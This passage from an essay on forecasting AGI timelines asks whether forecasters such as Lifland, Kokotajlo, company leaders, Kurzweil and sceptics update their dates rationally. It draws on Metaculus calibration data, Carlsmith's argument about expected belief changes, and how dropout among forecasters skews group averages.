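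*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* points to a different fault, which is stating ranges that are too narrow. It looked at 16 numerical questions relevant to how fast or how safely AI was developing. Eight results were faster or less safe than Metaculus had predicted and eight were slower or safer, so there was no overall lean. But only two of the 16 fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have fallen. If the results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly about one time in 500. Both were predictions of how many papers would appear on a topic. Forecasters whose ranges are too narrow will have to make large revisions later, even if they revise honestly.

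The long-running AGI questions are even harder to interpret because the people answering them change. Readers of *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested that different people may answer related questions and that many forget to update their answers. When a crowd's date moves, it may be because new forecasters have joined or because earlier ones have returned after a year.

Pooling could help with some of these problems. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) considers pooling forecasts of different events when there are only a few forecasts of each. For AI, that would mean testing each person's revisions across many questions with known outcomes, such as benchmark scores and revenue. Pooling a hundred people's revisions of the *same* AGI question would help much less, because they read the same METR report on the same day, and if AGI arrived in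 2028 they would all move to 100% together.

### Expecting to change your mind

Carlsmith argues that evidence should usually lead people towards the truth, so someone who thinks an event unlikely should expect to find it less likely as time goes on. He calls it a red flag if she keeps revising upwards instead. He is writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but his reasoning also applies to arrival dates.

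A Bayesian can sometimes know in advance that her estimate will probably rise. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. Your chance of dying is now 8%, but it will probably rise to 10%, because you probably won't see the sign. A forecaster who thinks AI progress may hit a wall in the next few years is in a similar position. Each year without a wall should raise her probability of AGI by 2040, even if she still thinks AGI by then is unlikely. But it shouldn't rise above the probability she would give if she were sure there was no wall, just as your chance of dying doesn't rise above 10% when you see no sign.

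Under that limit, if Lifland gave advanced AI by 2036 a 10% chance in 2021, he should have thought there was at most a 20% chance that his figure would ever reach 50%. It reached 50% within four years. He began at slightly more than 10%, and the definitions behind the two figures may differ, so this is suggestive but not conclusive. The reasons he has given suggest that the rise came partly from surprising evidence and partly from a first figure that was too low.

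Carlsmith thinks that many people make this kind of mistake because they believe things in the abstract without quite feeling them. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he used one of the new ones. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be alarmingly clever. She says she will put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But if she would really feel 50% sure of catastrophe when she met such a model, her figure today should be 42%. By the rule on rising probabilities, someone at 18% should give at most a 36% chance to ever reaching 50%, but she gives an 80% chance to meeting the model that would take her there.

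*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports evidence from an experiment and from betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. AI forecasters get a steady supply of weak signals from product launches, demonstrations and benchmark scores. Overreaction to these may partly explain the mood swings about AGI in 2025 and 2026. If the models of February 2026 were about as good as a forecaster had expected, seeing them should have changed her date very little.

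Lifland doesn't seem to have ignored strong evidence when he revised his forecast by three years in November 2026, since his own group's model had given such a speed-up a very low probability. The revision may still have been too large or too small.

Carlsmith also describes someone worried about AI who said in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A forecaster who treated AGI dates this way would move her date earlier after every impressive model and leave it unchanged after every disappointing one. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't fit that description, because both moved their dates later in 2025.

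### Other people's opinions, and who stops talking

Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, group loyalty and status do more to stop people changing their minds than loyalty to an earlier forecast does. He asks people to notice who was wrong but not to mock anyone for changing their mind. A group can also pull a forecast towards its own view, as Lifland's friends may have done. If Lifland could name an argument or fact he learned from them, that would suggest he gained information and not just their confidence, but he has forgotten some of his reasons.

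A group's average forecast can also change because people stop answering. Suppose ten enthusiasts give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and ten doubters give it 20%, for an average of 40%. After a disappointing year, the enthusiasts fall to 50% and the doubters to 15%. If everyone keeps answering, the average drops to 32.5%. If half of the doubters lose interest and stop answering, it is 38%, and the crowd seems to have barely reacted. If half of the enthusiasts stop out of embarrassment instead, it is 27%, and the crowd seems to have overreacted, even though each person's revision is the same in all three cases.

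People who stop talking about AGI seldom announce it, so they are easy to miss, as are people who drop out in studies of failed prophecies. Those who are still publishing dates after several misses may therefore be unusually stubborn, or unusually interested in getting the answer right. Lists of failed predictions may make this worse because they can only include people who name dates. Anyone who stops naming them, as Yudkowsky did, won't be listed for new misses.

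### Three kinds of forecaster

The tests that separate learning from reinterpretation, such as whether a forecaster quotes her old forecast accurately, give different results for different kinds of forecaster. The table applies them to the people with the fullest records.

| | AI Futures Project (publishes distributions) | Company leaders | Ray Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old forecast | Republished with original wording; some reasons forgotten | Amodei narrowed his claim about code after the deadline | Counts late arrivals as successes |
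| Direction of changes | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | Musk's date moved later | 2029 and 2045 unchanged; the cure for ageing moved later |
| Misses | Graded its own scenario and paid a critic for finding errors | Benioff had to press Amodei for details | Defends most of them |
| What would show it wrong | Stated milestones, though the main one keeps changing | An outsider had to write the criteria for Anthropic's forecast | A bet covers 2029; nothing covers 2045 |
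| Probabilities to test | A few | Almost none | None |

Forecasters who publish distributions do best, but a sceptic could still object to them. AI Futures Project says that throughout its revisions it has believed that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built, that they might come soon, and that people should prepare. No change of date would contradict these beliefs. The date could slip from 2027 to 2035 and the group could still say that AGI might come "soon", just as Dorothy Martin could keep believing in aliens after the flood she predicted didn't come. But unlike Martin, the group attaches probabilities to "soon". If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, those probabilities will score much worse than a more cautious forecaster's, whatever the group believes by then.

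Its members also seem to have taken their dates seriously in their own lives. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money within about three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% by then. People who act on their stated probabilities are more likely to believe them, but sincerity didn't make Camping's followers good at learning.

Company leaders are harder to judge. They know things about their products that outsiders don't, but an early date for AGI can help them attract investors and staff. Benjamin Todd found their near-term promises useful if one allowed some extra time, which counts in their favour. The clearest sign of reinterpretation is in the arguments over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Sam Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but later dismissed the term while suggesting that AGI was "sort of" here. Announcing that AGI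 has arrived without defining it resembles a religious group's claim that a prophecy came true unseen, except that outsiders can test the model. Demis Hassabis's estimate of three to five years, made in early 2025, won't run out until 2030.

Kurzweil's case shows why a steady forecast isn't enough evidence of Bayesian learning. Neither statistical test applies to him, because he gives dates without probabilities and has never changed the two that matter most. Someone who had ignored all the evidence since 1999 would have the same record as someone who had been right from the start. He defends his dates by arguing that opinion has moved towards him, since most forecasters on Metaculus now expect him to win his bet with Kapor. But given how he grades his past predictions, he would probably also find a way to defend these two dates if they turned out to be wrong.

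### Sceptics have forecasts too

The case for rationalisation is strongest where a theory of AGI is compatible with any evidence. In April 2025 one sceptic complained in an online post that people who expect a very sudden take-off can always explain away the weakness of current AI, and that they made the same argument before ChatGPT, the go-playing program AlphaGo and AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 began the present boom. The sceptic also thought that the community predicting AGI sounded like a millenarian movement awaiting the end of the world, and that its members encouraged one another to name ever shorter timelines.

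The complaint is fair to someone who expects AGI to appear without warning, because nothing that happens beforehand can count against that view. It is less fair to *AI 2027*, which set out what should happen each year, and the forecasters later reported that progress was slower. Lifland's account of his own forecast gives some support to the charge about social pressure. But the dates moved later as well as earlier, and the published reasons include evidence that anyone can check.

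The post made its own prediction that on 1 January 2030 there will be no AGI and it will still not be imminent. It gave no probability, so this is a fixed-date claim. If the sceptic was 97% sure that there would be no AGI by then, and a rival was 50% sure, its absence would favour the sceptic by only 1.9 to 1, while its arrival would favour the rival by almost 17 to 1.

The sceptic's post relied partly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy, on which the best models of the time scored below 5%. In the discussion that followed, the sceptic said that a high score in the next few years would show progress towards AGI, and that the lack of one would show slow progress. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the harder successor to those puzzles ought to make the sceptic less confident. But the sceptic had also said in advance that even a perfect score would not prove that a system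 was AGI, so keeping to the prediction would not mean changing the criteria afterwards.

The post also claimed that most experts and superforecasters put AGI closer to 50 or 100 years away. That was already doubtful for experts. In the 2023 survey, their median date for machines to do every task was 2047, though their median date for machines to do every occupation was far later.

Gary Marcus is a sceptic who has revised his forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in 2025 that Marcus and Yann LeCun, another prominent doubter, used to think AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it came at all, but now thought it was probably about ten years away. That is close to the median of 2035 that Lifland gave a few months later, although Marcus and Lifland disagree about almost everything else to do with AGI. Marcus's revision presumably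 went against his reputation as a sceptic, which makes it better evidence of learning than a revision that protected his reputation.

The sceptic's prediction that AGI will still not be imminent in 2030 will be the harder half to settle. "Imminent" might mean within a year or within ten, and the people who once expected AGI by 2030 will still be forecasting, probably with new dates. The sceptic could fix this now by naming a measure, such as a median date later than 2040 in the next large survey of AI researchers. Otherwise both sides will be able to claim in January 2030 that they were right.
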